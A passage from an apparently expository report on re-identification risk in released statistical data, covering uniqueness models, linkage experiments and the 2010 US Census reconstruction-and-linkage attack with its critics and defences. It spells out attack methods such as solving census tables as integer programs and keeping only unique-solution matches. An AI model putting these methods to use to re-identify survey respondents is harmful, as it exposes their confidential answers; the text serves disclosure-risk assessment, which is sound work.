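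Agents can also help with the framing, for example by writing a table that converts job titles into occupation codes. Language models already do related work in commercial matching services such as FutureSearch. According to its documentation, the user describes what counts as a match in a plain sentence, and the system recognises that "Big Blue" means IBM.

Such a conversion table can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 names and 10,000 records, 670 true matches and 3 false ones agreed on sex, birth year, district and occupation. Suppose a rough conversion cuts the share of true matches that agree on occupation from 80 to 50 percent. If its mistakes are random, about 420 true matches still agree on all four variables, along with about 3 false ones. The intruder loses more than a third of the true matches, but precision barely falls. If the table wrongly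 puts many different jobs under one code, records of different people agree more often and precision falls too.

An amateur with a coding agent could therefore do serious damage with a release as detailed as that one. The 2018 reservation now protects a release much less than it did, and an assessment should no longer count programming skill as a barrier. It is still difficult to get the outside data and to find out which claims are correct.

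The same tools help an office that has never employed a linkage specialist. The office is better placed to use them than an intruder because it knows the true matches. It can see at once when an agent has written a bad blocking rule or misread a column, mistakes that an intruder may never notice.

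## How often matches to released microdata are correct

Free software can now produce thousands of claimed matches in an afternoon. For each match, a tester has to ask how likely it is that the record belongs to the named person. Statisticians have built models that estimate this probability from the released file alone. A few experiments have measured it by linking real files whose true matches were known.

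### Unique in the file, unique in the population

A sample unique is the only record in the file with its combination of linking variables. A population unique is the only person in the population with their combination. A population unique who is in the file must also be a sample unique, but a sample unique may share its combination with many people who are not in the file. If 20 people in the population share a sample unique's combination, a match to that record is right one time in 20. If the intruder knows that the target took part, the match is certain, as it was with Tom Birch.

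In the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), the US Census Bureau follows thousands of households for several years. *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024), a National Academies expert panel report, gives the share of households that are sample uniques, meaning they are unique in the survey's 2020 public file.

| Characteristics the intruder knows | For one adult | For two adults |
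|---|---|---|
| Sex, race, ethnicity and state | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Also year of birth | 21.4% | 72.3% |
| Also level of education | 59.2% | 91.4% |
| Also number of children | 77.8% | 92.6% |

Every respondent represents at least 387 people, so the panel thought that households unique in the sample on a few basic characteristics were unlikely to be unique nationally. More than nine in ten households were unique in the sample on a slightly longer list of characteristics, and the panel thought some of these were probably unique nationally too.

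A quick way to find the riskiest records is to check how few details make each one unique. The only widow under 20 in a file is more likely to be unique in the whole population than someone who stands out only when age, occupation, district and number of children are combined. A free program called SUDA ranks records this way.

The chance of a correct match also depends on whether the intruder starts with a record or a named person. The 45 percent precision for records 3, 4 and 5 of the invented health survey assumed an intruder who starts with a record and guesses among the people who fit it. If the intruder instead starts with a named person and finds that exactly one of the three records fits, the chance is 20 percent, because 15 people in the population fit one of these records and only three of them are in the file. Common combinations count for more in this calculation because more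 people have them.

### Estimating the number of lookalikes

Most offices have only the survey, so they have to estimate the number of lookalikes. Let μ be the expected number of people outside the file who share a sample unique's characteristics. If the actual number varies randomly around μ (technically, if it follows a Poisson distribution), then:

chance that the record is a population unique = e^(−μ)

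chance that a match to it is correct = (1 − e^(−μ)) / μ

| Expected lookalikes (μ) | Population unique | Match is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 19 | almost never | 5% |

μ is hard to estimate for a combination that appears in the file only once. *Assessing identification risk in survey microdata using log-linear models* (Skinner and Shlomo, 2008) estimates it from how common the parts of the combination are. Suppose a file is a 1 percent sample of a million people. One person in 100 is aged 71, one in five is retired, and one in 100 lives in Hillside. If the three characteristics were unrelated, Hillside would have 20 retired people aged 71. But if nine in ten people of that age are retired, the true number is 90. The simplest model, which treats the characteristics as unrelated, therefore makes a match look more than four times as likely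 to be correct as it is.

Adding a term for the link between age and retirement fixes this, but adding too many terms causes the opposite error. A model with a term for every possible combination reproduces the file. It estimates that each sample unique represents 100 people, so every match gets a 1 percent chance of being correct, even if the record belongs to someone who really is unique. Skinner and Shlomo therefore developed criteria for deciding which terms to include. They found the risk estimates were stable across models that met these criteria. On a large survey, the estimates varied more but still suggested a usable upper bound.

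As a shortcut, some offices estimate the number of lookalikes from the survey weights. *Record level measures of disclosure risk for survey microdata* points out that if all the weights are equal, this method gives every sample unique the same risk. The log-linear model can tell a rare combination from a common one, so it shows which records need protection. According to the National Academies, its main limit is that it can't handle many linking variables at once, so offices often repeat the calculation with different sets of them.

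### The Rocher model

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, built a model that can handle more variables, up to 47 in their tests. They imagine a health insurer that publishes records on 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, and it describes a failed cancer treatment. The insurer objects that the record could belong to any of the other 99,000 customers. The model estimates how much that objection is worth, in four steps:

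1. It estimates how common each value of each variable is.
2. It estimates how strongly each pair of variables is related. Fifteen variables form 105 pairs, few enough to estimate from a small sample. This structure is called a Gaussian copula.
3. From these it calculates p, the probability that a random person has exactly the target's combination of values.
4. For a population of n people, it calculates the chance that the target is unique, (1 − p)^(n−1), and the chance that a match is correct, (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np).

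The last two formulas are nearly the same as the earlier ones, with np in place of μ. The advance is the method for estimating p for combinations that appear in the file once or not at all.

Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations, built by choosing different columns from five sources, including a US census file and a leaked Turkish population register. They had data on everyone in each population, so they could check the estimates. With a 1 percent sample, the model's estimate of the share of people who are unique was off by 4.1 percentage points on average. Given a random unique person and a random non-unique person, it rated the unique one as more likely to be unique 84 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the data source. Among people it gave a more than 95 percent chance of being unique, about 6.7 percent were not.

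They also applied the model to the best-known case in the field, in which Latanya Sweeney identified the hospital records of a governor of Massachusetts from his ZIP code, birth date and sex. Under the model, he had a 58 percent chance of being unique on those three variables, so her match had a 77 percent chance of being right. If the records had also shown that he had five children, that chance would have been 99.8 percent.

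The paper's most quoted claim is that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans. The calculation covers only Massachusetts and gives the share of people who would be unique on those attributes.

### Objections to the model

The paper was a reply to critics such as Daniel Barth-Jones, who re-examined the governor's case in 2012. They had argued that released files are always incomplete, so nobody can be sure that a match is the right person. The model is a good answer to this because it can measure the doubt, which is sometimes very small.

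The formulas are a weaker answer to an older objection, that data contain errors, because they assume that the intruder's information and the file agree exactly. If each of 15 attributes has an independent 95 percent chance of agreeing, all 15 agree for only 46 percent of people. A Fellegi-Sunter score can tolerate some disagreements, but it then has to accept more lookalikes. Müller, Blien and Wirth (1995), in *Identification risks of microdata*, called the unreliability of measurement "a natural barrier to identification".

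The model also assumes that the file is a random sample, which hospital data, for example, are not. Rocher and colleagues suggest training the model on a census sample and then applying it to the hospital file. The largest population in their tests had 8.8 million people, and the US "population" was a 1 percent census file of 3 million, so the claim about Americans goes well beyond the population sizes on which they could check the model.

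Health researchers have since tried to estimate more directly how often an attack would succeed. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* uses copulas to generate an artificial population from the released file, draws a sample from that population, and counts how often matches between the sample and the population are correct. The method was very accurate in its developers' tests against three earlier estimators. It ignores errors in the intruder's data unless the tester adds them.

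### Forecasting results for a larger population

The share of correct matches falls as the number of candidates grows, because there are more lookalikes, so a trial with a few thousand names is by itself a poor guide to a search through millions. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, propose a formula for this decline. Its two parameters are the average amount of information the linking variables carry and the heaviness of the tail, meaning how many people have very rare combinations of values. The tester measures the share of correct matches at several small sizes, fits the two parameters to the results and forecasts the share at larger sizes. For example, if 99 percent of matches are correct among 100 people and 80 percent among 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 people is about 21 percent.

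The formula fitted 476 measured curves well. The table shows the typical forecasting error, in percentage points, when the trial covered only part of the population.

| Type of matching | Trial on 10% of the population | Trial on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching on tables of characteristics | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| Matching on a few points from a long list, such as purchases | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Machine learning | 10.2 | 18.3 |

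The usual alternatives, such as fitting an exponential curve, had errors of 9 to 43 points in the same tests. But the machine learning cases used faces, writing style, location traces and phone contacts, so nobody has yet shown that the formula works for classifiers that link survey records. The formula also assumes that the target is always among the candidates, which favours the intruder.

Rocher and colleagues warn that a low average rate of correct matches does not make a release safe. If 5 percent of matches are correct, some people are still identifiable, and the average doesn't show who they are. When the distribution has a heavy tail, the number of unique people keeps growing with the population even as their share falls.

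### Experiments with outside data that anyone could get

Models cannot show how well real outside data agree with a real release, so researchers have to link the two and check. In the earliest large project to do this, around 1990, the University of Mannheim, Germany's Federal Statistical Office and a survey research centre tried to identify people in the microcensus, an official sample survey of German households. One experiment, reported in *Disclosure risk for microdata stemming from official statistics* (Blien, Wirth and Müller, 1992), drew on a handbook of German scientists and scholars, a source a real intruder might use. An independent trustee who could see the true identities checked the claimed identifications.

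They tried a matching procedure and discriminant analysis, a forerunner of today's classifiers that finds the weighted combination of variables that best separates known groups. They concluded that a real intruder would have more difficulty than people often assumed. Blien, Müller and Wirth (1993), in *Needles in haystacks are hard to find*, reached the same conclusion with exact and statistical matching. The project's main report, Müller, Blien and colleagues' *Die faktische Anonymität von Mikrodaten* (1991), became the basis for Germany's rules on releasing microdata. But these findings are more than thirty years old, and an intruder at the time might have had to type in the handbook by hand.

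The test on German firms mentioned earlier, from Breithaupt and Gottschalk's *Disclosure Risk for Firms in Combined Firm-Datasets* (2025), compared 5,500 firms from the protected survey with 2.5 million in a credit agency's database, which resembles databases that anyone can buy. Details taken from the firms' websites included whether a site mentioned research or a security standard. The researchers scored each pair of firms for similarity and claimed one match for each firm in the survey.

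| Outside data | Correct claims, best setting | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Websites only | 1 | 0.02% |
| Business database only | 5 | 0.09% |
| Both | 21 | 0.39% |

Breithaupt and Gottschalk made one claim for each firm, so precision and recall were both about 0.4 percent. This was far better than random guessing, which would have produced about 0.002 correct claims. When they cut the candidates to 104,900 firms, including the right ones, the share of correct claims rose to 1.4 percent, so an intruder who could narrow the search by other means would do better. The firms they identified were mostly large ones and manufacturers. Breithaupt and Gottschalk did not use machine learning for the matching itself and left that to future work.

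In both German tests, the outside data held too little information about each target. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* shows the same limit with face photographs and genetic records. The researchers used a program to predict visible traits from the photographs, then matched those traits to the genetic records. The best-scoring match was seldom right, and using people's actual traits made it right only slightly more often, so better predictions could have added little.

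### Experiments with better data than an intruder would have

Another group of tests used confidential or specially collected outside data. *Re-identifying register data by survey data* (Bender, Brand and Bacher, 2001) used detailed life-history interviews with 273 people who also appeared in Germany's social security register. Their register records were mixed with a random sample of 19,082 others born in the same two years. Insurance numbers showed the true matches. The interviews and register records shared 14 variables, including occupation, region, earnings and number of children.

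Nearly 69 percent of the records in the register file were unique on those variables, but the interviews and the register often disagreed about the same person. Occupation agreed for 151 of the 273 people, number of children for 183, and exact income for only 2. Because people round, 94 percent of incomes in the interviews ended in a zero, compared with 16 percent in the register. Leaving income out, and assuming that the disagreements were independent, only about 8 percent of people would have identical values in both sources on all the other variables.

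Bender and colleagues then ran k-means in a standard statistics package. They gave each interviewed person a separate cluster and looked for the register record nearest its centre. After they dropped 45 people with missing values, 25 of the remaining 228 were nearest their own record, a precision of 11 percent and a recall of 9 percent of the original 273. Giving occupation ten times the weight raised the number to 39, for a precision of 17 percent and a recall of 14 percent. An intruder could not have known that this weighting worked better.

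They also tried a simple distance measure, which found under half a percent of the people when it searched the whole register file, and about 10 percent only when they limited the search to the 273 register records known to belong to the interviewed people. K-means did much better, but with one person per cluster it also amounts to picking the nearest record. The difference probably comes from how the two procedures scaled the variables, so the experiment can't show whether learning helps.

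In a follow-up, *Re-identifying register data by survey data using cluster analysis*, Bacher, Brand and Bender found that the number of people identified rose with the share of the population in the register file and fell when they added irrelevant variables, which make the distances between people less informative. More variables therefore don't always help an intruder, unless the method can learn which to ignore.

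In the largest test of this kind, the Census Bureau took about 28,000 records from SIPP's 2014 panel and searched for the same people among more than 90 million in linked tax and Social Security records. It used 36 variables covering four years, including age, race, sex, number of children and six kinds of income. Within each state, it separated metropolitan from other areas. It compared records by Euclidean distance and by taxicab distance, which adds up the absolute differences. It counted the closest candidates as suspected matches and then checked them against an internal file.

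Taxicab distance produced no correct match in 72 percent of the areas, compared with 14 percent for Euclidean distance. An office that had tried only one of them would have formed a very different impression. Age was the most revealing variable, and households outside metropolitan areas were easier to find. The Census Bureau judged the results "better than expected" and left the public file unchanged.

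The National Academies panel found the study encouraging but too limited to settle the question. The test was stringent in one respect, because it used tax records that no intruder would have. But those records lacked home values, education and assets, which data brokers sell, and they covered only people who file tax returns. The Bureau also represented each household by its highest earner, although the ages of two adults reveal far more than the age of one.

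The panel's most important criticism concerned precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct. The Bureau accepted up to five candidates for each record, so at least 80 percent of its suspected matches had to be wrong, apart from a few cases with ties. A careful intruder would claim a match only when the best candidate is much closer than the second best. Suppose the right person is among the five candidates for 300 of 1,000 records. Precision is then 300 out of 5,000, or 6 percent. But if 50 records have one candidate much closer than the others, and 45 of those candidates are right, an intruder who claims only those 50 matches has a precision of 90 percent. An office that reported only the 6 percent would miss the 45 people most at risk.

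### Random forests on activity data

One study, *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018), compares machine learning with simpler methods on official microdata. It used the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), whose participants wore a movement sensor for a week. The researchers trained classifiers to predict each person's record number from their activity on Monday to Wednesday, then tested the classifiers on activity from Thursday and Friday. Both the training and test data also included age, sex, education, income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth.

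| Information used, 4,720 adults in 2003–2004 | Correct |
|---|---|
| Six demographic variables only | about 81% |
| Activity only, support vector machine | 0% |
| Activity only, random forest | 5.9% |
| Both, support vector machine | 85.6% |
| Both, random forest | 94.9% |

Each person received one claimed match, so these figures are both precision and recall. Compared with using demographics alone, the random forest removed almost three quarters of the errors and the support vector machine removed about a quarter. With one activity total per day instead of one every 20 minutes, the random forest's gain was smaller, and 87 percent of its matches were correct. For children, 62 percent of matches were correct with demographics alone and 87 percent with a random forest and 20-minute activity totals.

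The 94.9 percent is a poor guide to the risk of a real attack. The "outside" data came from the same people, the same sensor and the same week, and the demographic details in both sets came from the same interview, so they could not differ. The only candidates were the 4,720 adults in the file, while the country has more than 200 million. Someone who is the only 40-year-old in the file with a given education, income, ethnicity and birthplace will share those details with a great many people nationally. The researchers had in mind an employer whose wellness programme collects activity data on staff who also appear in a health provider's file. That employer would have a similarly short list of candidates, but a different device and different weeks would make the match harder.

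### Where the comparison with simpler methods is missing

| Experiment | Outside data | Targets and candidates | Precision | Recall | Machine learning compared with a simpler method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Research interviews with the same people | 273 people, 19,355 records | 11–17% | 9–14% | No, k-means acted as a distance method |
| Census Bureau test of SIPP | Confidential tax and Social Security records | 28,000 records, 90 million people | About 20% at most | No correct match in 14% or 72% of areas | No |
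| Na and colleagues | The same people on other days | 4,720 adults in both files | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| Breithaupt and Gottschalk | Business database and websites | 5,500 firms, 2.5 million firms | 0.4% | 0.4% | No |

The only experiment in the table that compares the two kinds of method has the least realistic outside data. The early German project tried both on realistic data, but its classifier was far simpler than a random forest. Khvatov and Neyman's 2026 comparison used simulated records. The 2025 linkage of a cancer registry to insurance claims used real records, and gradient boosting beat hand-written rules, but neither file was a public release.

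The low match rates for SIPP and the German firms therefore apply only to distance methods, and a trained classifier might do better. It would probably gain more on SIPP, which has dozens of variables over four years, including changes in income and family size that the Census Bureau did not use. The German data contain much less evidence for a classifier to combine. When Breithaupt and Gottschalk grouped the firms by industry, size, region and security standard, fewer than 1 percent were alone in their group.

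## Rebuilding records from census tables and linking them

Statistical offices have long treated tables as safer than microdata, and in 2010 the US Census Bureau applied much stricter rules to microdata. The microdata covered a 10 percent sample, identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people and showed no category with fewer than 10,000 people nationally. The tables covered everyone, down to the census block, the smallest area for which the bureau publishes figures. The main tables had no minimum population, and some of the country's 6.2 million inhabited blocks had a single resident.

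The Bureau later tested whether an intruder could turn those tables back into records, a process statisticians call reconstruction. A team led by John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, rebuilt a record for everyone in the census, linked the rebuilt records to files with names, and checked the matches against people's confidential answers. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment in full.

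The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. The team used 34 of these sets, 18 for blocks and 16 for tracts. A tract contains about 86 inhabited blocks on average. The tables cover block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not Hispanic). Before making any tables, the Census Bureau swapped the locations of some pairs of households with the same number of people and the same number of adults. It was more likely to swap households that stood out, such as one with the only person of a particular race in the block. A reconstruction can therefore recover only the swapped data.

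### Turning tables into equations

Suppose an invented block has five residents. Three are White and not Hispanic, and each is in a different age group. The other two are women aged 30 to 34, one Black and one Asian. A table of sex by age for Hispanic residents shows that one of these two women is Hispanic, but doesn't show which. Let a and b be the numbers of Black women of that age who are Hispanic and not Hispanic, and let c and d be the same for Asian women. The tables give three equations:

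a + b = 1 (one Black woman aged 30 to 34)

c + d = 1 (one Asian woman aged 30 to 34)

a + c = 1 (one Hispanic woman aged 30 to 34)

Counts of people must be non-negative whole numbers, so only two solutions remain. Either the Black woman is Hispanic (a and d are 1) or the Asian woman is (b and c are 1). Another table counts race by ethnicity for the whole block, without sex or age. It shows one Black Hispanic resident and no Asian Hispanic residents, so a is 1 and c is 0. Together, the tables determine the Black woman's full record, although no single table shows it.

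Abowd and his co-authors did the same for every block in the country. For each block, the 34 table sets distinguish 25,956 types of person, which is 2 sexes × 103 ages × 126 combinations of race and ethnicity. Most of the counts must be zero, because few blocks have more than a few hundred people. The team wrote the problem as an integer program, which means finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of constraints, and solved it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The solver returned one set of records that fitted all the tables, picking arbitrarily where several sets did.

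One of the blocks in the paper, in Alabama, has 16 residents. Two tables of sex by age determine the sex and age group of all 16 before the solver runs. The block tables give age in single years up to 21, then in bands of two to five years up to 84. The solver then has to assign each resident a race and ethnicity. With 126 possible combinations and 16 people who all differ in sex or age group, there would be more than 10^33 ways to do this. The table of race by ethnicity gives the number of residents with each combination, which cuts the number of ways to at most 16!, or about 21 trillion. If 15 residents had one combination and one had another, only 16 ways would be left, and the tables of sex by age for each racial group would usually identify the resident who differed.

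A zero in a table is very useful to an intruder. If a block's table shows no Asian men, the intruder can rule out every possible record for an Asian man in that block, and tables for small blocks are mostly zeros.

### Checking for a second solution

An intruder who finds one set of records that fits the tables still needs to know whether it is the right one. The team therefore ran a second integer program to find the set of records that fits the tables and differs most from the first. If the two sets are identical, the block has only one solution, and the intruder knows that the rebuilt records exactly match those in the file the Bureau used to make its tables. This check uses only published figures.

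Adding two residents to the invented block would make it ambiguous. Suppose both are men aged 67 to 69, one Black and one Asian, and one of them is Hispanic. Suppose also that the block now has one Black Hispanic and one Asian Hispanic resident. Then either the Black woman and the Asian man are Hispanic, or the Asian woman and the Black man are. The other three residents have the same records in both solutions, so at most four of the seven records, or 57 percent, can be wrong. Abowd and colleagues call this percentage solution variability. An intruder can calculate it for any block and ignore the blocks where it is high.

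Solution variability was zero in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. These blocks average about 22 residents, compared with roughly 114 in the rest. The result probably understates what an intruder could achieve, because the team loosened the constraints from the tract tables to make the check fast enough for the whole country, which can only add possible solutions. The team also left out 159 of the 177 block tables, including several that describe how people are related to the head of their household. The paper explains how to add those relationship tables to the equations.

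### Linking the rebuilt records to names

The rebuilt records have no names, so the team needed outside data. The Bureau had bought files from four marketing and data companies between 2009 and 2011. The files listed names, addresses, sexes and dates of birth, but not self-reported race or ethnicity. An intruder who linked the files to the rebuilt records would learn people's race and ethnicity.

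The linkage was simple. Within each block, a program looked for a rebuilt record with the same sex and exact age as each named person, and removed matched pairs from the lists so that nobody matched twice. It then repeated the search on the remaining records, using age group instead of exact age. Each match attached a race and ethnicity to a name. The Bureau counted a match as confirmed only if that person's census answers gave the same block, sex, age or age group, race and ethnicity.

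Of the 286.7 million commercial records with a usable block, only 106.3 million (37.1 percent) listed the person in the block where the census found them, with the right sex and age group. The others could still match a rebuilt record by chance, because a block often has another person of the same sex and age.

The linkage produced 166.1 million claimed matches. The Bureau confirmed 68.5 million of them, a precision of 41.2 percent. Even a perfect reconstruction could have led to at most 106.3 million confirmed matches, or 64 percent of the claims, because only that many people had correct commercial records.

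The team compared the 41.2 percent with a baseline, the accuracy someone could reach by inference without the person's own record. Guessing that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity in their block was right for 45.9 percent of the claims, so on average it was more accurate than reconstructing and linking the records.

### The critics' case

*Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) recounts that Abowd had called an earlier version of these results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming" in court testimony. That version included a worst case in which the intruder had the names and addresses from the census. In that case, the intruder made 238 million claimed matches, of which about 180 million were right, equal to 58 percent of the population.

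The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. Random records also match some real people, and the demographers' simulation suggested that chance would account for most of the matches the Bureau had reported.

Suppose, for simplicity, that 160 combinations of sex and single year of age are equally common. In a block of 100 people, a made-up record has a 47 percent chance of matching at least one resident on both. In a block of 200, the chance is 71 percent. If nearly all the residents are White and not Hispanic, a made-up record with that race and ethnicity that matches a resident on sex and age will usually match on all four characteristics. A method can therefore produce a high match rate without revealing anything about any individual.

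*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) argues that the confirmed matches mostly repeat information the census is meant to make public. If a table shows that 95 percent of a block's residents belong to one racial group, anyone can guess a resident's race with 95 percent accuracy. The Bureau publishes race by block so that people can learn such things, which is why the paper calls its own demonstration a "simple inference non-attack".

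Muralidhar (2022) raised a third objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that the tables allow a practically infinite number of reconstructions, each giving different identities to the records. The Bureau had reported the results of one of them. Unless it could prove that this reconstruction was unique, or that most reconstructions gave the same person the same record, anyone could refute a claimed identification by producing a different reconstruction.

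Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, argue that rebuilding a record accurately doesn't identify anybody, so measuring the risk by the quality of the reconstruction exaggerates it. They also argue that statistical offices can prevent reconstruction with traditional methods of disclosure control, and that the size of the areas for which an office releases exact counts matters even more than the method it chooses.

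The critics also argued that, in practice, an intruder has no confidential file to tell right claims from wrong ones. Ruggles accepted that a private investigator might in theory try to use rebuilt records, but expected the investigator to give up after learning that most of them were wrong. The national figures support this, since nearly six in ten claims were false and the commercial files used to make them were wrong for most people.

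### The people an average hides

The reply depends on what counts as a breach of confidentiality. Abowd and colleagues give the example of a study that linked smoking to lung cancer. Insurers used the result to charge smokers more, which harmed a smoker who had taken part, but the study did not breach his confidentiality because it would have reached the same conclusion without him. Finding his record in the released data and reading that he had cancer would be a breach, because the information came from his own participation.

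The team compared what an intruder can infer about a person from the census with what the intruder could infer if that person's answers were missing. Repeating the census without each person in turn would be impractical, so the team used the two baseline guesses to approximate the second case. The majority guess gives everyone the most common race and ethnicity in the block. The proportional guess picks at random in proportion to the block's mix, so if one resident in 20 is Asian, it guesses "Asian" one time in 20.

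The paper gives an example of a block with 20 men. Twelve are White, five Black and one Asian, all not Hispanic, and the other two are a Hispanic White man and a Hispanic Black man. All are 20 years old except the Hispanic White man, who is 21. An intruder knows everyone's name, sex and age, and wants to learn the 21-year-old's race and ethnicity. Guessing the most common combination in the block is always wrong for him, and guessing in proportion to the block's makeup is right one time in 20. The rebuilt records contain exactly one man aged 21, so the attack is right every time. If his census answers were left out, the rebuilt records would contain no man aged 21, and the attack would find no match for him.

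The example also shows how an attack can be less accurate on average than the majority guess and still be dangerous. The intruder can't tell the 19 younger men apart, so the program assigns their records more or less at random and can expect to get nine right. With the 21-year-old, that makes ten out of 20, or 50 percent. The majority guess gets 12 right, or 60 percent, but all 12 are White men, and it is wrong about everyone else.

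Nationally, 44 percent of people were the only person of their sex and age in their block. The most exposed people were the only ones of their sex and age group in their block, differed from the block's majority in race or ethnicity, and lived in a block whose records could be reconstructed in only one way. They numbered 3.4 million, about 1 percent of the population.

| Precision for claims about | Rebuilt and linked records | Majority guess | Proportional guess |
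|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, using the commercial files | 41.2% | 45.9% | not compared here |
| The most exposed group | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

The majority guess scores a little above zero in the second row, probably because swapping changed which group was the largest in some blocks.

This answers the critics on three points. The matches for these people can't be due to chance or to knowledge of the neighbourhood, because both baselines fail badly. Only one set of records fits the tables for each of their blocks, so nobody can produce a different one that also fits. And even if most claims are wrong, an investigator can use the tables to find the blocks with one solution and the residents who are unique in them, then keep only the claims about those residents.

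Abowd and his co-authors also fault the simulation by Ruggles and Van Riper for letting one common record match many people. In the calculation above, the made-up records for the block of 100 would match under 40 percent of the time if each resident could match only once. That reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. A stronger point is that the published tables give the exact number of men and women in each age group in each block, so chance plays no part in reconstructing sex and age group. Only race, ethnicity and exact age are uncertain.

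The 95.4 percent covers only people whose outside record had the right block. Only 37.1 percent of the commercial records did, and an intruder can't tell which ones. Some people with an out-of-date address would match the record of a stranger who now lives in their old block. The team also used people's confidential answers to decide who differed from the majority. An intruder would have to use the rebuilt records to decide that, and some of the unusual ones would belong to households that swapping had moved in from elsewhere. Both problems would lower an intruder's precision, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

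US law forbids any publication from which an individual's census data can be identified, regardless of whether it matters that someone learns a detail such as that person's race. Commercial databases often lack data on children, and other 2010 tables described same-sex couples, adopted children and overcrowded homes. The risk is not purely hypothetical, because experts who redraw voting districts already keep databases with names and addresses and routinely convert census tables into records to improve those databases.

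### Exchanges since 2023

Simson Garfinkel, a co-author of the experiment, responded to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer in the *Journal of Official Statistics* in 2023. They replied in *A Rejoinder to Garfinkel (2023)*, describing the older protection methods in the subtitle as "still a viable option". Keller and Abowd (2023), both then at the Bureau, took the opposite position in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*.

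Travis Dick and colleagues rebuilt census records with a different method, gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train neural networks. They then ranked the rebuilt records by how likely each was to be real. The ranking helps an intruder decide which records to start with and which to leave out, even without proof that only one set of records fits a block's tables. Their attack did much better than baselines that knew only the general distribution of the population. In *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata* (2023), Sánchez, Jebreel, Muralidhar, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues disputed that this kind of attack threatens privacy.

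The journal version of the Bureau's experiment, published by Abowd and colleagues in the summer of 2025, relies on checking whether the tables allow only one solution. This check is the best answer to Muralidhar's objection. The objection was fair when it appeared, because the earlier figures came from one arbitrary solution and were mostly averages over everyone. In August 2026, *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) still gave the older total of 52 million people re-identified through commercial data, while the full paper gives 68.5 million.

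Neither total measures the harm well. Many of the confirmed matches are people in the local majority, and Francis is right that the attack adds little about them. The group of 3.4 million is much smaller, but the tables revealed information about its members that could only have come from their own answers.

### Swapping, added noise and the cost in accuracy

The team also tested how well other protections would have shielded the most exposed group. It applied swapping to the 2010 records at a low and a high rate, applied the system the Bureau built for the 2020 census to the same records, and ran the attack on each resulting set of tables. The 2020 system uses differential privacy. It adds noise to the counts, then searches for records that match the noisy counts as closely as possible, so that the final tables agree with each other.

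| Protection applied to the 2010 records | Precision for the most exposed group | Records that agree with the original census |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of records swapped | 98.2% | 91.1% |
| 50% of records swapped | 76.4% | 62.6% |
| 2020 system | 21.7% | 36.6% |

With the 2020 system, the attack did about as well as the proportional guess had done on the real 2010 tables. Even after a drastic swap of half the records, three in four claims were correct.

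Swapping 50 percent of the records leaves more than 50 percent of the claims correct, probably because a swapped household usually takes its unusual member out of the block without leaving a similar person behind. The intruder then finds no record of that sex and age group and makes no claim. If one in three swapped people were replaced by someone of the same sex and age group but a different race or ethnicity, precision would be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05/3), or 98.3 percent, at the 5 percent swap rate and 75 percent at the 50 percent rate, close to the measured figures. Swapping therefore mostly lowers recall, hiding some people completely but giving an intruder little reason to doubt the remaining claims.

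An intruder could also try to undo the swapping, which this experiment did not attempt. If a household in one block matches a named family in everything except location, and a household in a nearby block matches another family in the same way, the Bureau probably swapped the two.

The team concluded that the kind of suppression used in the 1980 census would not stop the attack either. Publishing exact counts only for larger areas, as Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer suggest, would remove much of the detail that makes the equations solvable. Many statistical offices could do that, but it is difficult for the Census Bureau because states use its block counts to draw voting districts with nearly equal populations.

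The last column of the table measures users' main complaint. Under the 2020 system, just over a third of the records agreed with the original census on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Critics say that such noise makes the data unusable, according to the Georgetown Center. Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data*, which defends added noise, says users had earlier worried that the Bureau would give up too much precision for privacy. Alabama sued in 2021, with the support of 16 other states, to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in the figures for voting districts. A court denied the request and the state dropped the case. The group America First Legal later tried to have the 2020 results invalidated. After courts dismissed its claims, it asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear an appeal. The noise did not affect the state totals that determine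 seats in Congress.

Agreement between records is a harsh test of a system designed to keep totals accurate. If the noise typically moves a block's count by 3 people in either direction, the error for a block of 50 is 6 percent. In a district of 1,000 such blocks, independent errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 95 people in 50,000, or 0.2 percent. People who study one small town or a small minority benefit little from this cancelling, so their complaint is still valid even if the system suits its main purpose. Heavy swapping preserves the number of people and adults in each block but moves their other characteristics around, and the Bureau's team judged that swapping enough to be safe would do too much damage to the statistics for voting districts.

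The amount of noise an office needs also depends on how well it can calculate the remaining risk. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) derives tighter limits on what an intruder can gain, uses the 2020 census as a case study, and reports that such limits allow about 20 percent less noise for the same risk. The Bureau can no longer use swapping or differential privacy, because the Commerce Department, which oversees it, banned both in 2026.

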